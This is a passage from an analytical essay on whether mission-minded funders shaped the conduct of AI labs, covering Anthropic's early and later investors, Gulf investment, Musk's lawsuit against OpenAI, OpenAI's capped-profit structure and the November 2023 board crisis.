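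Some people in the same circle declined to invest, including a writer on AI risk who did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and worried that owning shares might bias him in the company's favor. Anthropic's early funders were therefore unusual even among people who feared AI, because they also accepted that building it was a sensible response. People who thought the lab shouldn't exist were unlikely to become shareholders and argue for that view from inside.

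### What Anthropic told commercial investors

In 2021 Anthropic said publicly that it would use its money for research, and Amodei said he was glad to have investors "that support us in this mission". A year later the company still described its plans almost entirely as research, including work on safeguards built into a model so that the model needs less correction after training.

Anthropic added products to the description of its purpose when it announced its Series C in 2023. It said it had been founded both to build AI products that people can rely on and to study AI's opportunities and risks. Amodei also thanked the new investors for supporting the mission, but he now defined it as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier".

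Anthropic was blunter in a private fundraising document, obtained by TechCrunch in April 2023, which proposed spending about $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. The company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A venture investor would see this as a promise of market dominance, but it could reasonably have confirmed Tallinn's fear of a race.

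Safety can appeal to an investor who cares only about money. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many early customers were businesses that worried about a model doing something unpredictable or making up facts. Nolan credits Anthropic's focus on safety with some of its popularity among corporate customers. Such an investor therefore has a reason to fund work on reliability, but little reason to support delaying a profitable model because it might help someone build a weapon.

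By May 2026 Anthropic was mostly talking about growth. It reported sales running at $47 billion a year and said the Series H money would go to safety research, computing capacity and products. The Series H announcement quotes a partner or founder from each of the four lead investors, and none of them mentions safety. Neil Mehta of Greenoaks comes closest, who praised how much Anthropic's "culture, mission, and commercial momentum" had reinforced each other.

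The first page of Anthropic's prospectus presents the company's unusual governance as part of a commitment to AI safety. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the company is trying to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He says the document mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Such brevity is unusual, because companies normally use a prospectus to disclose every risk they can identify.

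Some commercial investors had simpler reasons to invest. The venture firm Point Nine usually backs very young companies, but it invested in the Series G at a valuation of $380 billion. Point Nine explains in *Why We Invested in Anthropic* that the opportunity arose when Anthropic bought one of the firm's startups.

Others invested despite the mission. In *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, some unnamed shareholders complain that Amodei's support for regulation hurts the company and say they have little influence over him. Before buying, one investor wrote in his notes that he didn't think Amodei cared about making money. He considered this an unusual risk but bought anyway.

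Selection worked differently in the early and later rounds. The early backers and the founders chose each other partly because they agreed about AI, while the later investors chose a fast-growing company and tolerated its views. Those views were easier to tolerate while Anthropic's valuation was rising, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. It's much harder to know how these investors would react if the mission cost them money.

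### Whether the mission came before the money

The founders disagreed with OpenAI before Anthropic raised any money. Amodei told Fortune that the group left believing that models would keep improving as developers trained them with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give a model good values. People familiar with the departure told Semafor that the founders doubted whether OpenAI was focused enough on safety. At least eleven OpenAI employees moved to Anthropic.

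The founders' earlier work also suggests that they cared about safety before they had investors. The Series A announcement lists *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei co-wrote in 2016 while he worked at Google, among the team's earlier research. Their conduct is better evidence than their papers. In 2019, two years before Tallinn invested in Anthropic, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 out of concern about misuse. Stratechery's interviewer describes Anthropic's future founders as a driving force behind that decision.

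This is consistent with selection. The investors and Anthropic's founders held their views before the deal, and at least some of the founders had already acted on theirs. The investments by Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried in 2021 and 2022 therefore cannot have caused the founders' concern about safety.

Donors who feared AI may have had an influence years before Anthropic existed, though, because they helped fund the circle in which its founders worked out their ideas. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The foundation disclosed at the time that Dario Amodei advised it on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Tallinn had met Amodei through a research institute funded by donations.

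So the dates rule out Anthropic's own funding rounds as the origin of its mission, but not safety-minded philanthropy in general. It is also unclear who was persuading whom, since Amodei was advising Open Philanthropy and some of the funders' views about AI may have come from him.

Anthropic's founders believed in the importance of computing power and thought they had to study the largest models, whose cost was rising quickly. Their original plan therefore made it likely that they would need more money than sympathetic billionaires would provide, whereas a group studying small models could have relied on donations for decades. In that sense, the mission also partly explains why Anthropic later turned to commercial investors.

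The collapse of FTX is a rough test of whether a lab's conduct changes after it loses a like-minded investor. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Its shares in Anthropic passed to managers whose job was to recover money for creditors, so the largest mission-minded holding became a purely financial one. Ten months later, in September 2023, Anthropic published its main safety commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. Anthropic's interest in safety evidently did not depend on Bankman-Fried's money.

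The test doesn't prove much beyond that. FTX's shares carried no vote, so losing a friendly owner did not reduce Anthropic's protection in the boardroom, and other early backers still held their shares. Anthropic had also already received the $500 million. A lab that lost a sympathetic funder before receiving the money might have behaved differently.

### Anthropic without its early backers

Even if the early funders didn't create the mission, the lab might not have existed without them, or might have turned out differently. Tallinn himself thinks it would probably have existed anyway. In his view, the founders would have raised just as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, and in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did other companies founded by former OpenAI employees. He has a personal interest in this answer, since it makes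 him less responsible for adding a competitor to a dangerous race.

He is probably right about the Series A. The founders included OpenAI's former vice president of research and people who had worked on its GPT-3 model, and venture firms were already funding AI startups with less impressive teams in 2021. The Series B money would have been harder to replace. ChatGPT was still seven months away, Anthropic had no revenue, and Bankman-Fried and his companies were willing to supply nearly all of the $580 million. Google invested about half as much after ChatGPT came out.

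Without that round, Anthropic would probably have survived as a smaller lab or found a customer sooner, and either could have changed its conduct. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but held it back to address safety concerns. The company had a working version in 2022 and released it in March 2023, after OpenAI had shown how many people wanted a chatbot. A lab with $580 million in the bank can hold back a finished product for months, which may not be possible for a lab that needs to impress investors by the end of the year.

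The best case for the early money having had an effect is that the founders wanted to be careful and patient funding made that easier, even if the funders demanded nothing. In causal terms, the funding would be a mediator between mission and conduct. But the founders might have waited anyway. They had argued for holding back GPT-2 while at OpenAI, which had very different funders and released the full model before the end of 2019.

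The timing doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic held Claude back while mission-minded funders supplied all of its money, and released it soon after Google invested. Investor influence could explain this, but so could the release of ChatGPT in the same few months. Once a competitor had put a similar product in front of millions of people, keeping Claude private did much less to slow the race and put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage.

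Tallinn also suspects that the founders did not want venture capitalists' appetite for profit to play a large part in their early strategy. If so, Anthropic and its investors chose each other with equal care, and the founders expected the source of the money to affect the company. Tallinn says a list of sympathetic backers may also have helped with recruiting. In 2021 a researcher worried about AI might have hesitated to join another company building it, and his name on the announcement was some reassurance.

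Safe Superintelligence shows that a lab can fund a safety mission without mission-minded investors, at least in a better market. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 and announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Within three months the company had raised $1 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm whose founders ridicule fears about AI. In 2025, Greenoaks led a round that raised about $2 billion more. Greenoaks and two of the company's other backers, Sequoia and DST Global, later invested in Anthropic's Series H.

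Venture capitalists were therefore willing to fund a safety mission and wait a long time for returns, as long as the founder was famous enough. That supports Tallinn's view that Anthropic could have found other money, although investors in 2024 had seen ChatGPT, which was not yet out in 2021. This is little help in judging whether the choice of investor affects a lab's conduct, because Safe Superintelligence has no product whose release it could delay and has published so little that outsiders can hardly compare it with other labs.

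DeepMind shows how quickly an early selection of investors can stop mattering. Tallinn was an early backer and board member of the London lab, founded in 2010, and Elon Musk invested partly to keep an eye on the technology. Neither could stay a part-owner once Google bought the company in 2014. The founders obtained a promise of an ethics board as part of the sale. They later spent years negotiating unsuccessfully for more independence from Google.

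Co-founder Demis Hassabis continued to run DeepMind under Google, and its researchers kept publishing work on AI safety even though Google had no special interest in the subject. This again suggests that a lab's habits come more from the people who run it than from its first investors. But Google could always overrule those people, and Tallinn's early investment did not protect them from that.

### Gulf money

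Anthropic has also turned investors away. FTX's bankruptcy managers put its stake in Anthropic up for sale in early 2024. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei told the bankers not to sell to Saudi Arabia. The founders had the right to vet buyers but otherwise took little part in the sale. Their reported reasons for excluding Saudi Arabia were national security, the country's relations with China and its human rights record.

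They raised no such objection to other states. Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, was the largest buyer, taking about $500 million of the stake. The first sale brought in $884 million, and the bankruptcy managers sold the remaining shares within months, bringing the total to roughly $1.3 billion. Refusing the Saudis cost Anthropic nothing, because the proceeds went to FTX's creditors, who at worst lost a bidder.

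In July 2025 Wired obtained a memo in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that taking the money would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without access to that money. He concluded that it would be difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

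In the same memo, Amodei set a new limit. He would accept purely financial investments, but he still opposed building very large AI data centers in the Gulf because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments control over the supply of AI. He recognized that this limit might shift, since an investor who may contribute to the next round has some soft power, and the largest sums might be hard to get without concessions. He planned to raise what Anthropic could without concessions and to refuse if the investors asked for more.

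Qatar's sovereign fund joined the Series F two months after the memo, and Abu Dhabi's MGX took part in the Series G and Series H. The investors Anthropic named in May 2026 include no Saudi fund, so its original exclusion of Saudi money may still stand.

Abu Dhabi's Mubadala had been a shareholder since 2024, so the change had less to do with Abu Dhabi's ownership than with Anthropic itself wanting the cash. A fund that may invest again next year has something further to offer the company, unlike someone who buys shares from a bankrupt exchange.

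A lab that relaxes its rules about funders may relax its other rules next, because the same shortage of money puts pressure on both. Anthropic's record partly supports this. In February 2026, the month of its $30 billion Series G, the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped what many readers had understood as a promise to pause development if safeguards fell behind. But that same month it refused the US Defense Department's demand that it lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The refusal led the government to stop doing business with Anthropic, which cost the company far more than excluding the Saudis had.

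A lab's decision to loosen one rule about investors is weak evidence about the rest of its conduct and better evidence of how badly it thinks it needs capital. There is no public sign that Qatar or Abu Dhabi asked for the change to the safety policy, and it's hard to see why they would have cared about it more than any other shareholder. Competition is a more likely cause, since Anthropic's rivals were releasing new models without promising to pause.

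The Gulf states want data centers, advanced chips and access to the best models, so their influence would probably show up first in Anthropic's decisions on these matters. If Anthropic dropped its opposition to giant data centers in the region shortly before or after a large Gulf investment, that would be much stronger evidence of investor influence than a general weakening of its safety policy. Amodei's promise is unusually easy to check because he wrote down in advance which concessions he intended to refuse.

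## Enforcement: what mission-minded funders could do and did

Choosing a lab for its mission is much easier than holding the lab to that mission years later. A funder can enforce a mission only under three conditions:

- The funder can see a breach. This takes a definite promise and some way of finding out whether the lab kept it.
- The funder holds a lever, such as a vote, a contract, a right to sue, or further money that the lab needs and can't easily get elsewhere.
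- The funder is willing to use the lever, even at the cost of money, friendships or future influence.

For example, a donor would meet all three conditions by paying a lab $10 million a year and stopping if the lab released a model before publishing its safety tests. If the donor paid the whole sum on the first day, it would have no payments left to withhold. A breach would be almost impossible to establish if the donor asked only that the lab be responsible, because the lab could always defend its own idea of responsibility.

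### OpenAI's donors

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its donors had committed $1 billion. They included Musk, Sam Altman (now OpenAI's chief executive), LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. The donors never paid most of the $1 billion. According to TechStory, tax filings show the nonprofit received $133.2 million from its founding through 2021, about 13 percent of the pledge, and that one of the named donors, YC Research, gave nothing. Musk once claimed to have given $100 million, but AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million, and OpenAI puts it at less than $45 million.

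Withholding pledged money gave OpenAI's donors limited leverage, because OpenAI already considered the amount too small. Almost $870 million in pledges was unpaid, and the donors could have paid it out gradually as OpenAI kept its promises. But OpenAI's leaders decided in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years in an explicit attempt to gain influence. Karnofsky has said that part of the purpose was to get a board seat for a few years, so that the foundation could help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. The grant was more than a fifth of everything OpenAI's nonprofit received.

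Critics doubted the bargain from the start. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Hoffman (2017), who is not the LinkedIn co-founder, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted the approval of a respected safety funder. On this view, the foundation lent OpenAI its reputation and got little control in return. The tax filings weaken this argument because they show that $30 million was a lot of money for OpenAI. But Hoffman may still have been right that OpenAI wanted approval. Someone who later reviewed the correspondence and spoke with Karnofsky recalled Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join in, with no hard bargaining over the seat.

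The board seat let Karnofsky see what was going on at OpenAI. The same person said that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but added that it is hard to show what any one director changed. Karnofsky had little formal power. By 2021 he was one of six outside directors on a board that also included OpenAI executives.

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, while Karnofsky was on the board. He didn't object publicly. He may well have seen nothing wrong with the change, since the nonprofit kept control and OpenAI had few other ways to raise the billions it needed. So we can't learn much from his case about whether a donor's representative on the board would have opposed OpenAI over something he thought was wrong.

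Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped launch Anthropic. Some people who care about AI safety think losing this seat was a worse mistake than the grant, and are surprised that the foundation didn't fight harder to keep it. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she was one of the directors who fired Altman, though he returned within days. The firing is the closest thing to enforcement in the grant's history, but Toner acted as a director of OpenAI, and by then the foundation had no seat and no outstanding grant to withhold.

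### Musk's money and his lawsuit

Musk had more financial leverage than any other donor, and he used it in 2017 by suspending his quarterly donations. He testified that he gave OpenAI $5 million a quarter and paid $3 million a year in rent for its main office, according to one of The Verge's trial updates (2026). Altman testified that the suspension left OpenAI running "on a shoestring", according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. Reid Hoffman stepped in to cover the gap. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, so Musk's usual $20 million a year would have filled about two-fifths of the shortfall.

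OpenAI's 2018 donors included Good Ventures (Moskovitz's foundation) and Alameda Research (Bankman-Fried's trading firm). Both men later invested in Anthropic, so the two labs had similar funders, including two of the same people.

Musk wanted control in return for his money. According to a timeline published by OpenAI (2024), he and the other founders agreed in the summer of 2017 that they needed a for-profit company. He then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive, and the others refused. NBC Bay Area quotes his proposal that he should "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly once the board had grown to 12 or more members. In another post, OpenAI says he told his co-founders that he had been burned before by not having full control, and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on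 Mars.

OpenAI published this material while fighting Musk in court, and it chose which emails and call notes to release. Even so, the quotations are hard to reconcile with a donor who was simply defending a charity. Musk may have believed that he was the safest person to run OpenAI, and that controlling it would therefore protect its mission. But he was asking for the power to decide what OpenAI did, rather than asking it to keep a particular promise. By OpenAI's account, he was also willing to give up the purely nonprofit form that he later sued to defend.

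Musk stopped the payments but did not get what he wanted. He left, and OpenAI looked for richer investors. A donor's threat to leave is weak if the lab can replace the donor, and carrying out the threat can push the lab towards funders who care less about the mission.

In 2024, after founding xAI, Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He accused them of unjust enrichment and of breaching a charitable trust, which is a duty to use donated money for the purpose it was given for. Brockman disclosed during the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk asked the court to remove Altman from the board and to award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm. The case was worth up to $134 billion, according to The Decoder (2026).

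A nine-person jury in Oakland, California, heard the case over three weeks. In May 2026 it took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims the same day.

The Free Press Journal reports time limits of three years for the charitable trust claim and two years for unjust enrichment. OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm five years before the lawsuit. Musk testified that he had felt a little unsettled but believed OpenAI's reassurances that it would remain a nonprofit, that he gave more than $10 million after receiving them, and that he recognized a breach only in late 2022. On that account he would have sued in time, so the jury evidently thought he knew enough to sue much earlier. Mission-minded funders tend to trust the people they fund, and a funder who gives a lab the benefit of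 the doubt for a few years may lose the right to sue.

The jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk had given his money without conditions. A written condition on the first donation would have made both points much easier to settle.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and warned that the verdict set a precedent for looting charities. His prospects look poor. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge found substantial evidence for the jury's conclusion and said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* quotes law professor Shubha Ghosh as saying that such findings are very rarely open to appeal because the time limit is usually a clear rule. No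 ruling on an appeal was public by early December 2026.

OpenAI dismissed the lawsuit as a competitor's resentment. Musk's request that the damages go to charity counts against this, but a judgment that removed OpenAI's chief executive and took more than $100 billion from the company would also have greatly benefited xAI. Musk had also tried to buy his way back into OpenAI. *Musk Complicates OpenAI's Plan* reports that he offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets and that OpenAI's board swiftly rejected the offer.

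Even if Musk had won in court, the victory might have done little for safety. He was trying to enforce a legal form and a charitable purpose, and a nonprofit can still be reckless. New management or a richer charity could have changed OpenAI's priorities, but neither remedy would have required it to test a model more thoroughly or delay a release.

### What Anthropic's early backers could do

Anthropic's early backers seem to have had good access to the company but little power over it. FTX, the largest mission-minded investor, put in $500 million but received non-voting shares, so it had no say in electing directors. Moskovitz was later a board observer, also without a vote. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, did have a seat on Anthropic's small board until he stepped down in 2024. Neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz is known to have had a veto over releases or safety policy.

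Mission-minded funders couldn't take their money back either. An investor who sells shares in a private company is paid by the buyer, and the company keeps the original investment. Refusing to invest again would have given them some leverage in 2022, when Anthropic had few other sources of money, but almost none after Amazon and Google pledged billions in 2023.

It is also unclear what promise these backers could have enforced. Moskovitz reportedly believed Anthropic had a policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier, meaning it would not release models more capable than the best its competitors already offered. Such a policy would be meant to let Anthropic study powerful models without speeding up the race to build them. The issue became pressing in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented its largest version as better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests.

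At least one other person, a writer on AI who was not an investor, got much the same impression from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. The writer understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only its second-best models to the public until someone else moved first. Claude 1 and Claude 2 seemed to fit this plan, since both were weaker than GPT-4.

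People at Anthropic have given conflicting accounts:

- One researcher had studied the company's strategy before joining and never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the frontier. This researcher understood the plan as thinking carefully about when to release models.
- Another employee said that the idea of holding back was widespread in 2022.
- Several others told a critic of the company that holding back had been a rough priority at the time and never an explicit commitment.

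These accounts can all be roughly true. Anthropic's leaders may have intended to hold back in 2022 and changed their minds after ChatGPT set off a commercial race. Listeners who cared a lot about the race may have mistaken a plan for a promise. But in its fundraising document of April 2023, Anthropic proposed building a model ten times as capable as the best then available, which is hard to reconcile with a firm commitment to stay behind. If Amodei was still telling safety-minded backers by then that Anthropic would stay behind, he misled them. The known conversation took place six months earlier, so the dates don't show that he did.

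Defenders of the company also question whether Claude 3 meaningfully advanced the frontier, since it was only slightly better than GPT-4. Some critics find the whole argument naive because they think no company with hundreds of employees and billions of dollars in commercial investment would keep such a promise for long, whatever its founders intended. That may be a good prediction, but it doesn't excuse a company for encouraging people to believe the promise.

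For enforcement, the confusion matters more than who was right, because a funder can't show that a lab broke a promise if people at the lab disagree about whether it made one. Anthropic's written safety policy of September 2023 was much clearer, but it made the development of new models depend on the company's safeguards and did not commit the company to staying behind competitors.

Neither of the two best-known backers has said that he regrets investing. Tallinn accepts that it's fair to ask why someone who fears AI would invest in it. In 2021 he hesitated because he might appear to approve of Anthropic, and he discussed this with Yudkowsky around that time. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he allows that a difference may still emerge. Moskovitz remained uneasy in 2025 but was still a board observer. Their doubts are mostly about whether a company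 like Anthropic should exist, rather than whether it broke its word to them.

### The 2026 break with the safety community

Many of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of AI safety researchers and policy experts. In 2026 some prominent members of that community openly turned against the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September over safety concerns, and his resignation made headlines around the world.

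On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them. The protesters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. Former employees and others told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew.

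A spokesperson answered that Anthropic remained true to its vision. The spokesperson said the company is trying to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. This defends Anthropic's general strategy but doesn't address the protesters' objection that one part of the work is too dangerous for any company to do, however carefully.

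The critics know what worries them and are clearly willing to act, but they have hardly any influence over Anthropic. They have no seats on its board, and the share sale went ahead while they stood outside. Their strongest influence used to be over recruitment. A lab with 40 employees, most of them from one small community, would have been in serious trouble if that community had told people to stay away. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees and can hire from almost anywhere, although losing a few dozen of its best safety researchers would still do damage. The protesters' demand for a ban therefore makes sense, because a government could impose one without shareholders' help.

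### Does mission-minded money keep a lab honest?

The case for relying on mission-minded funders rests on three claims, each weaker than it sounds. The claims are that these funders care more about safety than profit, will notice if a lab strays, and have enough power to correct it.

Funders who care about safety still have conflicts of interest. Tallinn gives his AI proceeds to safety work, so a costly delay at Anthropic could leave him with less to give. Musk started a competing lab despite his fear of AI. A funder may also avoid criticizing a lab to protect the relationship, and the funder's reputation can shield the lab from other people's criticism. A few people in AI safety have complained that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign publicly for safety policies because it feared such policies might hurt Anthropic. These complaints are anecdotal, but they describe a funder reducing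 the pressure on a lab to be safe, which is the opposite of what the argument requires.

Noticing a breach is hardest in a lab's first years, because the founders are still working out their plans and most promises are verbal. By the time Anthropic published definite commitments, its early backers had already handed over their money. But a funder has the most power just before the first payment, when the lab hasn't yet had a chance to break its promises, and much less once the lab has a product that people will pay for. Only a lasting right, such as a board seat or a long-term written condition, would let a funder keep that power until breaches are easier to notice.

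Even a funder with some leverage may do harm by using it. If Tallinn sold his shares in protest, the buyer would probably be the kind of investor he had hoped to displace. That reasoning would justify staying in almost any situation, so a threat to leave is hard to believe. Musk did leave, and OpenAI ended up with investors who wanted a return.

The best reply is that funders who know and trust the people running a lab have little need for threats. They can give advice over dinner, recommend a safety researcher for a job or ask an awkward question before anyone has made a decision, and none of this leaves a contract or court record. The ties were close enough for such influence. Brockman used to visit the house that Karnofsky shared with the Amodeis, according to To Vima, and Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. A founder who respects a backer may also drop a bad idea because he can imagine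 the backer's reaction, without the backer ever knowing.

Informal influence is quite plausible, and it may describe most of what the early backers achieved. But shared beliefs could explain the same behavior. If Amodei and Tallinn both want a careful release, a friendly conversation between them changes nothing. The best evidence would be a case in which a founder planned to do one thing, a backer argued for another, and the founder agreed even though it hurt the company. There is no well-documented example from either lab. Informal influence also depends on particular friendships, so it may fade as a lab hires thousands of strangers.

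The lack of visible enforcement doesn't prove that funders failed, though, because some of them may have had nothing to enforce. Bankman-Fried lost control of his shares in November 2022, before Anthropic had released a product or published its main safety commitments. Karnofsky may have thought OpenAI's for-profit arm was a reasonable way to pay for the mission. Musk says he saw a breach, and he failed to correct it. It is less clear whether Moskovitz had anything to enforce. If he still believed in 2024 that Anthropic had promised to stay behind the frontier, Claude 3 was at least arguably a breach, and there is no public sign that he acted on it. But he may instead have decided that the promise no longer made sense once the race had started.

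Funders could make these cases easier to tell apart by writing down, before they invest, what they would count as a breach and how they would respond. At least one early Anthropic employee has done something similar, writing down some personal commitments before joining and adding others as topics such as the company's safety policy came up. The employee's reasons to quit include a severe or willful violation of that policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, without a good replacement. People can still disagree about whether a written condition has been breached. After Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, a critic asked how that could not be a violation, given that the company had changed the rules once they became too burdensome to follow.

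## Erosion: OpenAI's move from donations to commercial capital

Funders can also weaken a lab's mission. This erosion includes concessions that funders demand and those that a lab makes unprompted to attract investors.

Several other causes can produce the same change:

- The founders may have changed their minds. Their new view should then show up in emails and speeches before they start raising money, and they should stick to it when the company has plenty of cash.
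- The lab may be responding to a rival. Labs that aren't raising money should then make similar changes at about the same time.
- The lab may have learned something, for example that a test it promised to run measures nothing useful. It should then be able to publish the evidence, and some of its revisions over the years should make the rules stricter.

These causes overlap. A lab often needs money because a rival has more computing power, so pressure from rivals and investors tends to come at the same time. OpenAI is still the best place to look for erosion, because some of its investors put their demands into contracts.

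### The capped-profit company

Donations could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI's leaders wanted, so in March 2019 they created a company that could take investors' money, OpenAI LP, and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. For the first investors the multiple was 100:

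payout = the smaller of (the investor's share of profits) and (100 × the investment)

Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Its payout was therefore capped at $5 billion, 100 times its investment, and any profits due to it beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The firm had bought about 5 percent of the company, so without later dilution the cap would take effect only after OpenAI had paid out $100 billion. TechCrunch reported at the time that some people feared the new company would be no different from other AI startups.

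Later investors negotiated their own caps. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". It also cites 2023 press reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. On those terms, a cap of 6 times the investment would grow to about 37 times in ten years, and an investor earning 20 percent a year would never reach it.

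In other respects the structure was quite strict. Investors agreed in writing that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole investment. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But the lawyers Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI also rewrote its mission statement in 2019, removing a line that said a need to make money would not constrain its work.

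OpenAI designed the capped-profit company itself and offered it to investors. Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, sent his investors a letter apologizing for how foolhardy the deal looked, so he probably didn't dictate the terms. The other investor OpenAI named was Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. The founders had changed their minds about the cost of research before they had any investors, then gave up part of OpenAI's nonprofit legal form to attract some. That fits the definition of erosion, but only for the mission's legal protection. OpenAI's safety conduct had not obviously slipped, since it was holding back the full version of its GPT-2 model during the same months.

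OpenAI's plans for making money changed more. In 2019 it wrote that it would focus only on new technology, not commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to repay investors only after creating safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. By 2024 it had about 350 million monthly users and expected $3.7 billion in revenue and a loss of about $5 billion, according to the Georgetown University research center CSET (2024).

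### Microsoft and the crisis of November 2023

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI wouldn't disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns. It told Fortune (2019) that it could refuse to license any technology if doing so went against the mission. Microsoft's rights also excluded AGI, which OpenAI reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft added about $10 billion in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and came to own 49 percent of the for-profit company. No public evidence shows that Microsoft asked for weaker safety rules in return for either investment.

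Microsoft had no seat on the board that controlled the company. On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They told Microsoft only minutes in advance. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they feared Altman could create safety risks by commercializing products too hastily and with too little openness. They also allow that personal dislike may have played a part.

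Investors had no right to reverse the decision, but they tried to. Microsoft publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI while privately pressing the board to take Altman back. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, led a similar campaign among other investors. When the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, Microsoft announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research team there. It also assured OpenAI's employees that they would have jobs.

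About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. One executive told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. A director answered that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". Two days after the letter, the directors gave in. Only D'Angelo kept his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

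Many employees had a financial reason to sign. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing the shares at zero. After Altman came back, the sale went ahead at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

But money doesn't explain every signature. Some employees were loyal to Altman, and the board had given staff little explanation for firing him. Sutskever signed the letter despite having voted to remove Altman, and he left six months later to start a company devoted to safe superintelligence. He evidently thought saving OpenAI was compatible with caring about safety.

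Altman's reinstatement is the clearest case in OpenAI's history of investors making a demand and getting it. As far as anyone knows, they did not ask OpenAI to skip a test or release a model. The damage to the mission was indirect. Future directors would know that investors and staff could together overrule them, and would probably hesitate before trying anything like Altman's firing.

### Investors ask for a new structure

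In September 2024, *Exclusive-OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (Reuters, 2024) reported that the valuation in OpenAI's next funding round depended on whether the company could change its structure and remove the cap on profits. Two weeks later, another Reuters report, carried by Cyprus Mail (2024), described a plan to end the nonprofit's control and give Altman shares for the first time.

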